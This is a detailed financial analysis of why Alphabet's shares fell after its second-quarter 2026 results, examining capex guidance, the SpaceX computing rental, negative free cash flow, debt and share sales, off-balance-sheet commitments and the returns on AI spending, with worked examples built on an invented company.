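A disappointing quarter lowers a company's value mainly if investors expect the disappointment to last. If investors had treated the 1–2% shortfall in adjusted earnings as permanent and reduced Alphabet's value in proportion, the shares would have fallen by 1–2%. The abnormal return on 23 July was about −5.7%. Even the 1–2% estimate is probably too high, because a court ruling caused much of the shortfall and investors had little reason to expect the same charge every quarter. The weak points in reported profit probably explain at most about one percentage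 point of the fall.

The strong cloud results should have offset that. After the announcement, analysts raised their forecasts of third-quarter cloud revenue by 10.9% and of cloud operating profit by 17.7%, according to Kataria. They also raised their forecast of Alphabet's total 2026 revenue by 2%, but slightly lowered their forecast of its operating margin.

The first move in the share price also suggests that the results themselves did not alarm investors. Ortutay reported that the shares rose $2.71, or 0.8%, to $344.62 in after-hours trading. Her article covers the results but not the higher capital spending plan, so the price probably dates from before Ashkenazi announced it. By then, investors could already see the lower margin and the negative free cash flow. This is only one after-hours price, and many investors had probably not finished reading the release, but the rise is hard to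 reconcile with the idea that the profit figures caused most of the fall.

Alphabet's dependence on Anthropic does not explain the timing of the fall well either. When The Information reported the $200 billion commitment in May, Alphabet's shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading, so investors seem to have seen it as good news. They may have become more worried by July, but Alphabet published nothing new on 22 July about Anthropic's share of the backlog.

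Briefing.com's analyst concluded in *Alphabet slides as massive AI spending increase overshadows strong search* (2026) that investors' view of AI demand was unchanged, but they worried that demand was growing faster than Alphabet could economically meet it.

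## Why did a $15 billion increase in planned spending matter so much?

The surprise in Alphabet's capital spending was the full-year guidance, which has a midpoint of $200 billion. Before the results, the consensus for 2026 was $187.8 billion according to S&P Global (2026) and $187.1 billion according to the FactSet average that Axios quoted. The new midpoint was $12–13 billion, or nearly 7%, above those figures, and even the bottom of the range was more than $7 billion above them. Second-quarter capex was close to expectations, at $44.9 billion against the analysts' estimate of $44.8 billion given by SiliconANGLE.

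Ashkenazi attributed the increase to new capacity arriving faster. Taken literally, that means only the timing of the spending changed. A server that arrives in November instead of February costs the same, and Alphabet can start earning money from it three months sooner. If investors want a return of 8% a year, paying $15 billion a full year early costs them about $1.2 billion, which is trivial for a company of Alphabet's size.

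But if Alphabet were only buying next year's servers early, it should spend less in 2027 than investors had expected. Ashkenazi instead repeated that capex would rise significantly that year. The Next Web had mentioned this warning in June, but the increase would now start from a higher 2026 total. An investor who took "significantly" to mean 30% would have expected 2027 capex of about $240 billion under the April guidance and $260 billion under the July guidance.

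### What the new range implied for the second half

Alphabet spent $35.7 billion in the first quarter and $44.9 billion in the second, so the whole increase had to come in the last six months of the year.

| $ billion | April guidance | July guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Capex for 2026 | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Spent from January to June | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Left for July to December | 99–109 | 114–124 |
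| Midpoint of the second half, as a yearly rate | 209 | 239 |

The new range implied that Alphabet would spend 42–54% more in the second half than in the first. It also raised the annual rate of spending by $30 billion, because the extra $15 billion would be spent in six months. If Alphabet kept spending at the second-half rate, it would spend about $239 billion in 2027.

The pace at the end of the year would probably be higher still. If capex grew by the same percentage in each of the two remaining quarters, it would need to grow by 21% a quarter to reach $200 billion for the year, less than the 26% it had just grown. Alphabet would then spend about $54 billion in the third quarter and $65 billion in the fourth, and the fourth-quarter figure is equivalent to $261 billion a year.

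Alphabet already owed some of this money. The company counts capex when it pays, which can be months after delivery. In its quarterly filing, Alphabet reported $29.1 billion of unpaid bills for property and equipment at the end of June, up from $15.1 billion at the end of 2025. Paying them would use about a quarter of the second-half budget.

The filing also lists $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, $200.7 billion of it short-term. Most of the total is for technical infrastructure and parts for the TPU systems Alphabet sells, but it also includes energy and content licences. The long-term supply agreements generally run through 2030. Alphabet could still slow its spending, but it had committed so much money to suppliers beyond 2026 that investors had good reason to take the warning about 2027 seriously.

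### Why $15 billion can't explain a loss of $294 billion

Alphabet's market value fell on 23 July by about twenty times the increase in planned spending. The $15 billion increase equals $1.23 for each of Alphabet's 12.23 billion shares, while the class A shares fell by $24.40. Even if investors had been certain that Alphabet would get nothing for the extra $15 billion, the share price should have fallen by only about 0.4%. Excluding the part of the loss due to the wider market's fall leaves about $235 billion, which is still almost sixteen times the increase.

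Investors must therefore have changed their view of something larger, such as how much Alphabet would spend in later years, what that spending would earn, or how risky it was. A present-value calculation shows that even a small change of this kind can reduce Alphabet's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

In theory, a share is worth all the cash that its owner can expect from the company in future, with a deduction for the wait. At a *discount rate* of 8%, $108 next year is worth $100 today, because $100 invested at 8% would grow to $108. In general:

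present value = cash ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The total present value of an equal amount every year forever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. If the amount grows every year, the divisor is the discount rate minus the growth rate. The table applies these formulas to a loss of $15 billion in cash each year, with a discount rate of 8%.

| Expected cash is $15 billion lower | Present value of the loss |
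|---|---|
| Next year only | $14 billion |
| Every year for 5 years | $60 billion |
| Every year for 10 years | $101 billion |
| Every year forever | $188 billion |
| Every year forever, with the loss growing 4% a year | $375 billion |

A fall of $294 billion corresponds to a permanent loss of $23.5 billion a year, or of $11.8 billion a year if the loss grows by 4% annually. The second figure is close to the $12–13 billion by which the guidance exceeded the consensus. The whole fall would therefore make sense if investors expected Alphabet to overspend by about that much every year, rising over time, and to earn nothing from the extra spending. That seems much too pessimistic for a company whose cloud revenue had just grown by 82%.

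A slightly lower return on the entire budget is more plausible. Suppose Alphabet spends $240 billion a year, roughly the pace that the guidance implied for the second half. Suppose also that investors used to think each dollar of capex would bring in future cash with a present value of one dollar, and now think it will bring in 90 cents. The loss is $24 billion a year, which is worth $300 billion if it continues forever. If the heavy spending lasted only five years, however, investors would have to expect to lose about 31 cents on every dollar to justify the same fall.

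Risk can have a similar effect even if expected cash stays the same. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, investors divide next year's cash by the difference, 4%. Raising the discount rate to 8.3% means dividing by 4.3%, which lowers the value by 7%. Investors who became slightly more nervous about Alphabet's plans could have wanted that extra 0.3 percentage points of return.

These formulas are too simple to value Alphabet properly. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, a company worth $4.1 trillion should produce about $164 billion of free cash next year, and Alphabet was producing far less. Its shareholders were counting on much more cash in the distant future, which makes the shares even more sensitive to the discount rate than the example suggests.

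The size of the fall also can't show which of these views changed. Higher spending doesn't have to lower a company's value if the returns are good enough. Morningstar thought concern about capex was the likely reason for the fall in after-hours trading, but kept its estimate of Alphabet's fair value at $433 a share, 36% above the closing price on 23 July. It advised paying attention to the returns Alphabet was getting from its AI investments. Investors who sold had presumably become less sure of those returns, or expected to wait longer for them.

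### How capital spending reaches profit

The extra spending would also affect reported profit, but slowly, through depreciation that starts when an asset is ready for use. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet (2026) gives a useful life of about six years for servers and network equipment, and seven to 40 years for data centre and office buildings. The company does not depreciate land.

Data centres and networking equipment made up 40% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending, but the company does not publish the split between them. The estimate below assumes that a quarter of that 40% is networking equipment and the rest is buildings with an average life of 25 years. It also treats all capital spending as technical infrastructure, which is nearly true.

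| | Yearly depreciation on $15 billion | Yearly depreciation on $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers (60%), over 6 years | $1.5 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Networking equipment (10%), over 6 years | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Buildings (30%), over 25 years | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $25.7 billion |

The total for $200 billion would be about $23 billion if none of the 40% were networking equipment, and $28 billion if half of it were. The cost of the servers affects the total far more than this assumption does.

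Alphabet's operating profit was $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $161 billion a year. At that rate, depreciation on the extra $15 billion would lower yearly profit by a little over 1%, even if the new machines earned nothing. Once everything bought with the full $200 billion is in use, it would add more depreciation each year than the $21.1 billion the whole company recorded in 2025. The total will rise by less than that because some older equipment will reach the end of its six-year depreciation period in the meantime. But Alphabet expects to buy even more in 2027, which will add further depreciation.

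Much of what Alphabet has already bought has not yet reduced its profit either. At the end of June, it had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. If these had the same mix of servers and buildings as the assets already in service, they would add about $16 billion of depreciation a year. The real figure is probably lower, because buildings depreciate more slowly than servers and are likely to make up more of the unfinished assets, since they take the longest to finish. Total depreciation was $13.6 billion in the first half, 43% more than a year earlier, and it will keep rising for some time even if Alphabet stops raising its budget.

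Six years is also only an estimate of how long a server will be useful. In its list of risks, Alphabet notes that advances in technology could change how long it expects to benefit from its equipment. If servers lasted four years, the yearly charge on $120 billion of them would be $30 billion instead of $20 billion. Alphabet would have spent the same cash but would have two fewer years to earn it back.

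### Renting computing power from SpaceX

Alphabet's plan to rent more computing power would lower profit much sooner than buying machines would, because the company deducts rent as a running cost in the period when it uses the machines. Renting also costs more than owning similar machines for the same period if the supplier charges enough to cover its own costs and make a profit, which can be large when computing power is scarce.

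The best-known example is Google's deal with SpaceX, which SpaceX disclosed in a regulatory filing on 5 June. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips most AI companies use, along with processors and memory in SpaceX's data centres. Google's access grows over the summer at a reduced fee. Alphabet has owned a stake in SpaceX since 2015 (Euronews, 2026), so a small part of what Google pays may come back through the value of those shares.

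Google's full fee works out at about $8,400 per GPU per month. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs, or about $3,800 each. The two deals may cover different generations of chips, so the price gap doesn't prove that Google overpaid. But Google was willing to pay a high price to get capacity quickly.

The SpaceX fee is $11 billion a year, about the same as the yearly depreciation on $86 billion of Alphabet's own servers and buildings, using the mix in the depreciation table. This comparison makes renting look slightly more expensive than it is, because Alphabet would also have to pay for power and staff in its own data centres. Still, the rental could reduce profit in its first year by several times as much as the depreciation on the extra $15 billion of capex.

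The effect on margins depends on how much customers pay for the rented capacity. The SpaceX deal costs $2.8 billion per full quarter. The table adds that cost to second-quarter results.

| | Google Cloud margin | Alphabet margin |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, as reported | 35.6% | 34.0% |
| If Google resells the capacity at cost | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| If the capacity earns no revenue | 24.4% | 31.7% |

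In the middle row, Google loses no money, but its margin falls because it has added revenue without adding profit. Ashkenazi's phrase "modest margin pressure" fits that case reasonably well. But she was talking about the third quarter, and Google does not start paying SpaceX the full fee until the fourth.

Pichai discussed these deals on the call when Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked where the shortage was worst. He replied that some very large cloud customers needed more capacity, and that Alphabet was trying to support them. He said the cost might be very high over a few months, but the return would be very good over the life of the contract. He described the choice as whether to accept a six-month deal to serve a customer for several years.

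Suppose a customer offers Barnfield, the invented company, $1 million a month for five years, but Barnfield's own servers won't be ready for six months. Until then, it has to rent capacity for $1.3 million a month, so it loses $1.8 million. Its own servers then cost $650,000 a month to own and run, which leaves a profit of $350,000 a month for the remaining four and a half years. Over the whole contract, Barnfield makes $17.1 million on revenue of $60 million, a margin of 28.5%. If it refused to rent, the customer might go to a competitor and stay there.

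The argument works as long as Barnfield's own servers arrive on time and the customer stays. If the servers are a year late, Barnfield has to rent for 18 months and its margin over the contract falls to 15.5%. If the customer leaves after the first year, Barnfield makes only $300,000. Alphabet has some protection against losing customers because much of its future cloud revenue is under contract. But it has been short of capacity for several quarters in a row, so delays are harder to rule out.

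Pichai's six months seem to match the SpaceX contract, although it runs for almost three years. Virginia Business reported that either side can end the deal after 31 December with 90 days' notice. Google could leave around the end of March 2027, after paying the full fee for six months, or about $5.5 billion. Alphabet's filing lists a short-term lease from June with a non-cancellable commitment of about $5.8 billion, starting in the third quarter. The filing does not name the other party, but the dates and amount fit the SpaceX deal once the reduced summer fees are included. A Google Cloud spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*, also described the deal as short-term and said it would provide "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, the company's AI service for large businesses.

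But SpaceX could also give notice to cancel, perhaps because it wanted the chips for its own AI models or had found a customer willing to pay more. Google would then have 90 days to replace 110,000 GPUs.

By speeding up construction, the extra $15 billion of capex could let Google leave the SpaceX deal sooner. Leaving a year earlier would save $11 billion in rental fees, minus the cost of running its own machines. Investors could therefore read the higher capex guidance as partly good news about future margins. But Alphabet announced at the same time that it would both spend more on its own data centres and rent more from others, so investors could also conclude that even $200 billion a year was not enough to catch up with demand.

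The shortage might not last, either. SpaceX had unused capacity to rent out, and Jander (2026), in *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells*, noted a Bloomberg report from 1 July that Meta was setting up a business to sell computing power. Jander asked what it would mean for AI demand if Meta no longer needed all the chips it had planned to buy. More sellers would make it cheaper for Alphabet to rent capacity for a few months, but would also lower the price it could charge for its own capacity, which it is building to use for many years.

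## Where would the money come from?

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative figure in 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026).

Free cash flow leaves out money raised from investors. Alphabet had raised so much that it held $25.2 billion more cash at the end of June than at the start of the year, although Roytburg took the free cash flow figure to mean that more cash had left the company than entered it.

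| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27.7 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| 12 months to June 2025 | 133.7 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| 12 months to June 2026 | 185.7 | 132.4 | 53.3 |

The figures for the periods ending in June 2025 come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025). Over the following twelve months, operating cash flow grew by 39%, while capex almost doubled. Free cash flow for the latest twelve months was still $53.3 billion, but about $49 billion of that came from the second half of 2025. As those two quarters drop out of the twelve-month total, it will shrink quickly unless the second half of 2026 generates as much.

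The timing of payments both lowered and raised free cash flow. Growth in inventories, which include TPU systems awaiting sale, was enough to account for all of the second quarter's negative free cash flow, and that cash should come back as customers pay. But Alphabet's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by about $14 billion in the first half. If it had paid for those purchases on delivery, free cash flow for the half-year would have been about minus $9.7 billion instead of plus $4.3 billion, so the negative quarter was not just a side effect of selling chips.

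### Where the cash went in the first half

On Alphabet's July call, Ashkenazi said the company first works out how much investment its operating cash flow can support, then considers debt, and then considers selling new shares. She said it had turned to selling shares to keep its balance sheet healthy after borrowing so much. The cash flow statement in Alphabet's quarterly filing shows money from all three sources.

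| Money in, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 84.9 | Capex | 80.6 |
| Borrowing, minus repayments | 51.0 | Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| New ordinary shares | 30.5 | Stakes in private companies, minus sales | 20.4 |
| New preferred shares | 19.1 | Taxes on employees' shares | 12.1 |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Bonds and other securities, minus sales | 9.8 |
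| | | Other | 2.2 |
| | | Added to cash | 25.2 |
| Total | 189.2 | Total | 189.2 |

Cash from operations exceeded capital spending by $4.3 billion, which was less than the dividend. Alphabet raised about $100 billion from lenders and shareholders. It spent over half that amount on acquisitions (mainly Wiz and the energy developer Intersect) and stakes in private companies, and added another $35 billion to its cash and securities. Money is interchangeable, so one could equally say that investors paid for the data centres and the advertising business paid for Wiz. Either way, Alphabet was spending far more than it earned even before free cash flow turned negative.

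### How much of the $242.5 billion could Alphabet spend?

Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, almost twice as much as six months earlier. Most of the increase was its stake in SpaceX, which moved into this category when SpaceX listed on the stock market.

| Cash and securities, 30 June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and equivalents | 55.9 |
| Government, corporate and asset-backed bonds | 99.5 |
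| SpaceX shares | 80.0 |
| Other listed shares | 7.1 |

The SpaceX shares are the least useful for paying suppliers because selling them is restricted, their price can fall, and Alphabet would have to pay tax on the gain if it sold them. The total excludes another $14.1 billion of SpaceX shares with longer restrictions. Excluding all shares, Alphabet had $155.4 billion.

That would still have covered the second quarter's negative free cash flow 26 times. But Alphabet owed more than before. Its cash and bonds exceeded its long-term debt by $74.0 billion at the end of 2025 and by $57.2 billion at the end of June. If Alphabet had sold no new shares but done everything else the same, the June figure would have been under $8 billion.

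### A hundred billion dollars of debt

Alphabet's long-term debt was $98.2 billion at the end of June. Ashkenazi said on the call that it had been about $16 billion a year earlier, but the company's balance sheet for June 2025 shows $23.6 billion. By the balance sheet figure, debt roughly quadrupled in a year, rather than growing sixfold as hers implies.

Alphabet borrowed in six currencies in the first half of 2026: dollars, sterling, Swiss francs, euros, Canadian dollars and yen. Using several markets lets a company borrow more without finding all its lenders in one place. The $51 billion of bonds it sold in those six months pay average interest of about 4.2%, or $2.1 billion a year. That is only 1.3% of Alphabet's annual operating profit at its first-half rate.

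Alphabet reported $1.3 billion of interest expense for the second quarter, more than its bonds alone would account for. The total probably includes some of the $581 million of interest and costs from the Swedish lawsuit, so the recurring interest on its debt is lower than the reported figure.

Only $2.0 billion of Alphabet's bonds were due within a year, and some of its sterling bonds were not due until 2126. The company also had about $10 billion of unused bank credit. Its board had authorised it to borrow up to $25 billion through commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold to investors, and it had not used any of that programme.

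### The share sale of June 2026

On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. It said that demand for its AI services exceeded supply and that it wanted to pay for expansion "in a balanced way". Investors wanted more shares than it had planned to sell, so the next day Alphabet (2026) increased the total to $84.75 billion.

| Part of the plan | $ billion |
|---|---|
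| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 18.00 |
| Convertible preferred shares sold to the public | 16.75 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.00 |
| Ordinary shares to be sold gradually | 40.00 |

Alphabet received $49.6 billion from selling shares in June, after the banks handling the sale used their option to buy extra shares. It had yet to raise another $40 billion. Together these made the plan worth about $90 billion, the figure in the title of a law firm's note on the deal, Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* (2026) called it the largest equity offering in history, but the $85 billion in its title included the $40 billion not yet raised.

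Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett built, paid $351.81 for each class A share, and the public paid $355.20. By the close on 23 July, Berkshire had lost 9.7% on those shares and the public buyers had lost 10.6%. In its 1 June announcement, Alphabet had repeated its capital spending guidance of $180–190 billion. Seven weeks later, people who bought in June learned that the company would spend $15 billion more.

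The preferred shares are a mixture of debt and equity. Each has a face value of $1,000 and pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, about $1.2 billion in total, in cash or shares. In May 2029 they turn into ordinary shares, so Alphabet never has to repay the $1,000. Depending on the share price at the time, each preferred share converts into 2.816 class A shares if the price is about $355 or less, 2.252 if it is about $444 or more, and $1,000 worth of shares if it is in between. Alphabet also paid $1.0 billion for options that reduce the number of new shares it has to add if its share price rises well above $444, up to a limit.

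The remaining $40 billion is an *at-the-market* programme. Starting in the third quarter, Alphabet can sell shares on the stock exchange in small batches at times of its choosing, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026). It receives the market price on the day of each sale and can stop whenever it likes, whereas in an ordinary offering a company sells a large block of shares at one price on one day. Alphabet had sold no shares under the programme by the end of June.

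Most of this money is meant to offset the tax on employees' shares. Alphabet pays its employees partly in shares, and they owe income tax when they receive the shares. The company holds back some of the shares and pays the tax in cash, which is the $12.1 billion in the cash flow table. It plans to keep doing this, but to raise about the same amount by selling new shares, which will increase the total number of shares. Alphabet expected about $30 billion of the programme to cover taxes for 2026, with the rest available for other purposes.

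On the July call, Ashkenazi said that Alphabet had no plans "at this point" to sell more equity apart from this programme.

### What new shares do to existing owners

*Dilution* is the fall in each existing shareholder's portion of a company when the company issues new shares. Suppose Barnfield, the invented company, has 10 million shares worth $80 each, and one investor owns a tenth of them. To raise the $80 million it needs for servers in its third year, Barnfield sells 1 million new shares at $80 each.

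The investor now owns 1 million of 11 million shares, or 9.1% of the company instead of 10%. But Barnfield has $80 million more than before, which raises its value from $800 million to $880 million. Each share is still worth $80, so the investor has lost nothing yet.

The result depends on what the servers earn. Barnfield's operating profit of $40 million was $4.00 a share before the sale and is $3.64 after it. If the new servers add $4 million of profit a year, profit per share returns to $4.00. If they add $8 million, it rises to $4.36, and the investor is better off owning 9.1% of the larger company. But if other investors decide that the servers are worth only $60 million, Barnfield is worth $860 million and its shares fall to $78.18.

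Alphabet's dilution was small. The table compares the new shares with the 12.1 billion that existed at the end of March, assuming Alphabet sells the whole at-the-market programme at the 23 July closing price.

| | New shares | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold in June | 87 million | 0.7% |
| Preferred shares, when they convert in 2029 | 44–54 million | 0.4% |
| At-the-market programme | 126 million | 1.0% |
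| Total | 257–267 million | 2.1–2.2% |

Investors had also known about these sales for seven weeks before the July results, so the sales don't explain why the shares fell on 23 July. Semafor wrote that the pending $40 billion sale would put further pressure on the share price, which may be true while Alphabet is selling. The July results could still have changed investors' expectations of later share sales, because Alphabet's plans had become more expensive and its chief financial officer had ruled out further sales only for the time being.

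### Two quarters without buybacks

A buyback has the opposite effect of dilution. The company buys its own shares and cancels them, so everyone who keeps their shares owns a little more of the company. If Barnfield bought back 1 million of its original 10 million shares, the investor's stake would rise from 10% to 11.1%.

Alphabet's shareholders were used to buybacks. The company spent $28.3 billion on them in the first half of 2025, more than five times what it paid in dividends, but nothing in the first half of 2026. Its board had authorised $70 billion of buybacks in April 2025, and $69.5 billion of that was still unused at the end of June 2026.

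| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buybacks | $28.3 billion | none |
| Dividends | $5.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Change in the number of shares | −0.9% | +1.2% |

Total payments to shareholders therefore fell by 84%. Alphabet was no longer a large and regular buyer of its own shares, and nothing offset the shares it gives its employees. A company that spends $14 billion a quarter on buybacks can easily save cash by stopping them if business gets worse, but Alphabet had already stopped while business was excellent.

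Even so, the lack of buybacks was not much of a surprise. Investors knew that Alphabet had bought back no shares in the first quarter, and it was unlikely to buy any back in June, when it sold $50 billion of stock.

### More than $800 billion of promises

Alphabet's filing lists sums far larger than its debt. They are easy to misread because they include both bills that Alphabet will almost certainly pay and payments it hopes never to make.

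| Obligation at 30 June 2026 | $ billion | When it falls due | What makes Alphabet pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt, face value | 101.1 | 2026 to 2126 | The date of repayment |
| Purchase commitments and other contracts | 811.0 | $200.7 billion within a year, most of the rest by 2030 | Suppliers deliver, or a contract sets a minimum payment |
| Leases that have not started | 85.2 | Starting between 2026 and 2031, for 1 to 26 years | The lease begins |
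| Support for other companies' data centres | 43.8 | Over up to 15 years | Another company fails to pay |
| Guarantees for energy equipment | 7.6 | Terms run to September 2026 | Another company fails to pay |
| Funding for a private company, probably Anthropic | 20.0 | Up to 2030 | The company reaches agreed milestones |

Much of the $811 billion comes from long-term supply agreements that reserve factory capacity years ahead. This matters because other large technology companies want the same parts. Some energy contracts last until 2054. Many of these are *take-or-pay* contracts, under which Alphabet must pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it all.

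A purchase commitment differs from debt because Alphabet has not yet received the equipment it agreed to buy, and it owes no interest in the meantime. The commitments therefore do not appear as debt on the balance sheet. Adding them to planned capex would count much of the money twice, because much of it is future capex, recorded when Alphabet places the order instead of when it pays. Some of the rest will pay for parts in TPU systems that customers have already agreed to buy.

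Purchase commitments can be as hard to escape as a loan. About $610 billion of Alphabet's commitments falls due after June 2027. If Alphabet paid all of that by the end of 2030, it would pay an average of $174 billion a year, nearly as much as its operating cash flow over the past twelve months. The true average is lower because some energy contracts run much longer. Alphabet can afford this if cloud revenue keeps growing. If demand weakens, it will still have to buy much of the equipment or negotiate its way out of the contracts.

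### Paying if another company can't

The filing also covers *backstops*, or support for other companies, which could require Alphabet to pay up to about $51 billion. Of that, $43.8 billion is for data centres, and the other $7.6 billion guarantees purchases of equipment for projects that will supply Alphabet with energy. Roytburg wrongly wrote that Alphabet had spent the full amount on other companies' data centres.

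Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre for a young AI company that will pay rent of $10 million a year for 15 years. Banks may refuse to lend because the tenant could fail. If Barnfield promises to pay the rent in that case, the banks face less risk and the developer can build. The most Barnfield could owe is $150 million at the start, and this falls by $10 million with each year's rent the tenant pays. If the tenant fails after five years, Barnfield owes up to $100 million, but it can use the building itself or rent it to someone else.

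Alphabet's data centre agreements work in much the same way. Alphabet valued its liability under them at $0.8 billion, less than 2% of the maximum, so it evidently thought large payments were unlikely. This protection would be weaker if many tenants failed at the same time. AI companies are most likely to stop paying rent when demand for computing falls, and Alphabet would then have little use for their buildings. In its list of risks, Alphabet acknowledges that it could have excess capacity that it "cannot easily redeploy".

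The maximum for data centres under these promises had more than doubled in six months, from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025. Alphabet had also agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion of further backstops once it settled the terms.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that he disliked hearing about off-balance-sheet backstops because the term reminded him of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in separate entities. The comparison is a useful warning that such promises can add up, but Alphabet, unlike Enron, publishes the maximum it could owe under its backstops and records their estimated value as a liability.

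### A temporary need for money, or a different kind of company?

For years, Alphabet had produced more cash than it could invest and had returned much of the surplus to shareholders. Some investors saw the negative quarter as the end of that period. Axios called it a striking sight at one of the most cash-generative businesses in American history, and Luria described it as "kind of a negative milestone" that people may have thought Alphabet would never reach. Alphabet was now asking shareholders for money, and it had signed contracts that would keep its spending high until about 2030.

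The more favourable view is that Alphabet had a rare chance to expand and could afford to take it. Its operating cash flow was growing quickly, it could borrow for decades at low interest rates, and investors had asked for more shares than it first offered. Even Luria thought the market was overreacting. Morningstar expected free cash flow to remain negative in the coming quarters but didn't lower its estimate of what the shares were worth.

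Alphabet was in no danger of running out of money. To cover its remaining capex for 2026, it needed 13–23% more operating cash flow than in the second half of 2025, and that cash flow had grown by 33% in the first half of 2026. Even if capex rose to $260 billion in 2027 and operating cash flow stayed at the past year's $185.7 billion, Alphabet's cash and bond holdings could cover the gap of about $74 billion a year for two years, not counting dividends and without selling any SpaceX shares.

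Shareholders could still have good reason to sell. Alphabet could easily pay for its plans and still return little cash to them for several years, and Ashkenazi gave no date for when free cash flow would recover. Without the buybacks that had been returning cash to investors, much more of a share's value depended on what the new data centres would eventually earn.

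## Could the returns justify the spending, and what did analysts conclude?

Alphabet's capital spending seemed to be earning a good return by July 2026, but its public accounts don't show how good, mainly because it is hard to tell how much of the growth in Search came from the new machines. Most analysts who responded to the results still thought the shares were worth much more than their price, but several lowered their estimates because the cost of the build-out was rising along with revenue.

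### A rough estimate of the return

*Return on invested capital* is a company's yearly operating profit after tax, divided by the capital that produced it. For Barnfield, the invented company, that capital is the price of its servers minus depreciation so far. Ignoring tax, Barnfield earned $30 million on $30 million of capital in its first year, a return of 100%. In its third year it earned $40 million on $140 million, which is still 29%. But the extra $110 million of capital added only $10 million of profit, a return of 9%. That 9% would rise to 12% in the fourth year if Barnfield stopped expanding and kept its customers, because depreciation would reduce the capital while profit stayed the same.

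Alphabet's search business was very profitable long before the AI build-out, so the company's average return would also look high even if its new machines earned a poor one. A better test is to compare the extra profit with the extra spending. Operating profit in the second quarter was $9.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $38 billion a year at that rate. Capex in the twelve months to June was $132 billion. The return was about 29% before tax, or 23% after tax at an assumed rate of 20%.

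This estimate may be too low because much of the equipment was not yet in service. Alphabet added about $95 billion of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, including deliveries it had not yet paid for, while the total not yet in service grew by $44 billion. So only about half of what it bought had begun to earn anything. Measured against the $67 billion that Alphabet spent in the year to June 2025, which had had longer to pay off, the return was 57% before tax. Some capital spending also went to replacing old machines, which maintains profit instead of adding to it.

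But much of the depreciation was still to come. Assuming the same mix of servers and buildings as earlier, the $132 billion of equipment will add about $17 billion a year to depreciation once it is all in use. Alphabet's yearly depreciation had risen by only about $8 billion, so a further increase of roughly $9 billion a year remained.

The estimate also treats all of Alphabet's growth as a result of the new machines, although Google Services' profit grew by slightly more than Google Cloud's. The table combines Alphabet's results with year-earlier figures from Futurum Research's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) and interactive investor's *Google firm Alphabet tests investor nerves*.

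| Operating profit, $ billion | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 33.0 | 39.5 | +6.5 |
| Google Cloud | 2.8 | 8.8 | +6.0 |
| Other Bets | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Shared AI development and corporate costs | −3.4 | −5.8 | −2.4 |
| Total (after rounding) | 31.3 | 40.8 | +9.5 |

Google Services would have grown somewhat without AI data centres. The football World Cup helped YouTube, for example. Alphabet doesn't publish an estimate of how much AI contributed to the growth, so the next table uses several assumptions.

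| Method | Extra yearly profit | Capex | Return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate | $38 billion | $132 billion | 23% |
| Use capex from the year before | $38 billion | $67 billion | 45% |
| Subtract the depreciation still to come | $29 billion | $132 billion | 18% |
| Count half of Google Services' growth | $25 billion | $132 billion | 15% |
| Subtract depreciation and count half of Google Services' growth | $16 billion | $132 billion | 10% |
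| Subtract depreciation and count none of Google Services' growth | $3 billion | $132 billion | 2% |

The last row understates the return because it deducts the cost of machines that were not yet running without counting anything they will earn, and it assumes that AI did nothing for Search or YouTube. The return in any other row would satisfy an investor who wants 8% a year.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that Alphabet would earn $15–20 billion in 2026 directly from its computing build-out. That is 11–15% of the past year's capex, or 9–12% after tax if his figure is before tax. His estimate is more cautious than the simple one, but the return is still acceptable.

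### The case that the spending will pay

Analysts who liked the results thought the returns were already visible. JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth wrote that Alphabet's AI spending was still producing returns, citing 82% growth in cloud revenue and 17% growth in Search, according to Benzinga's round-up of analysts' notes, *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*. Morningstar also said returns were "showing up" across Alphabet's main businesses, and left its valuation at $433 a share.

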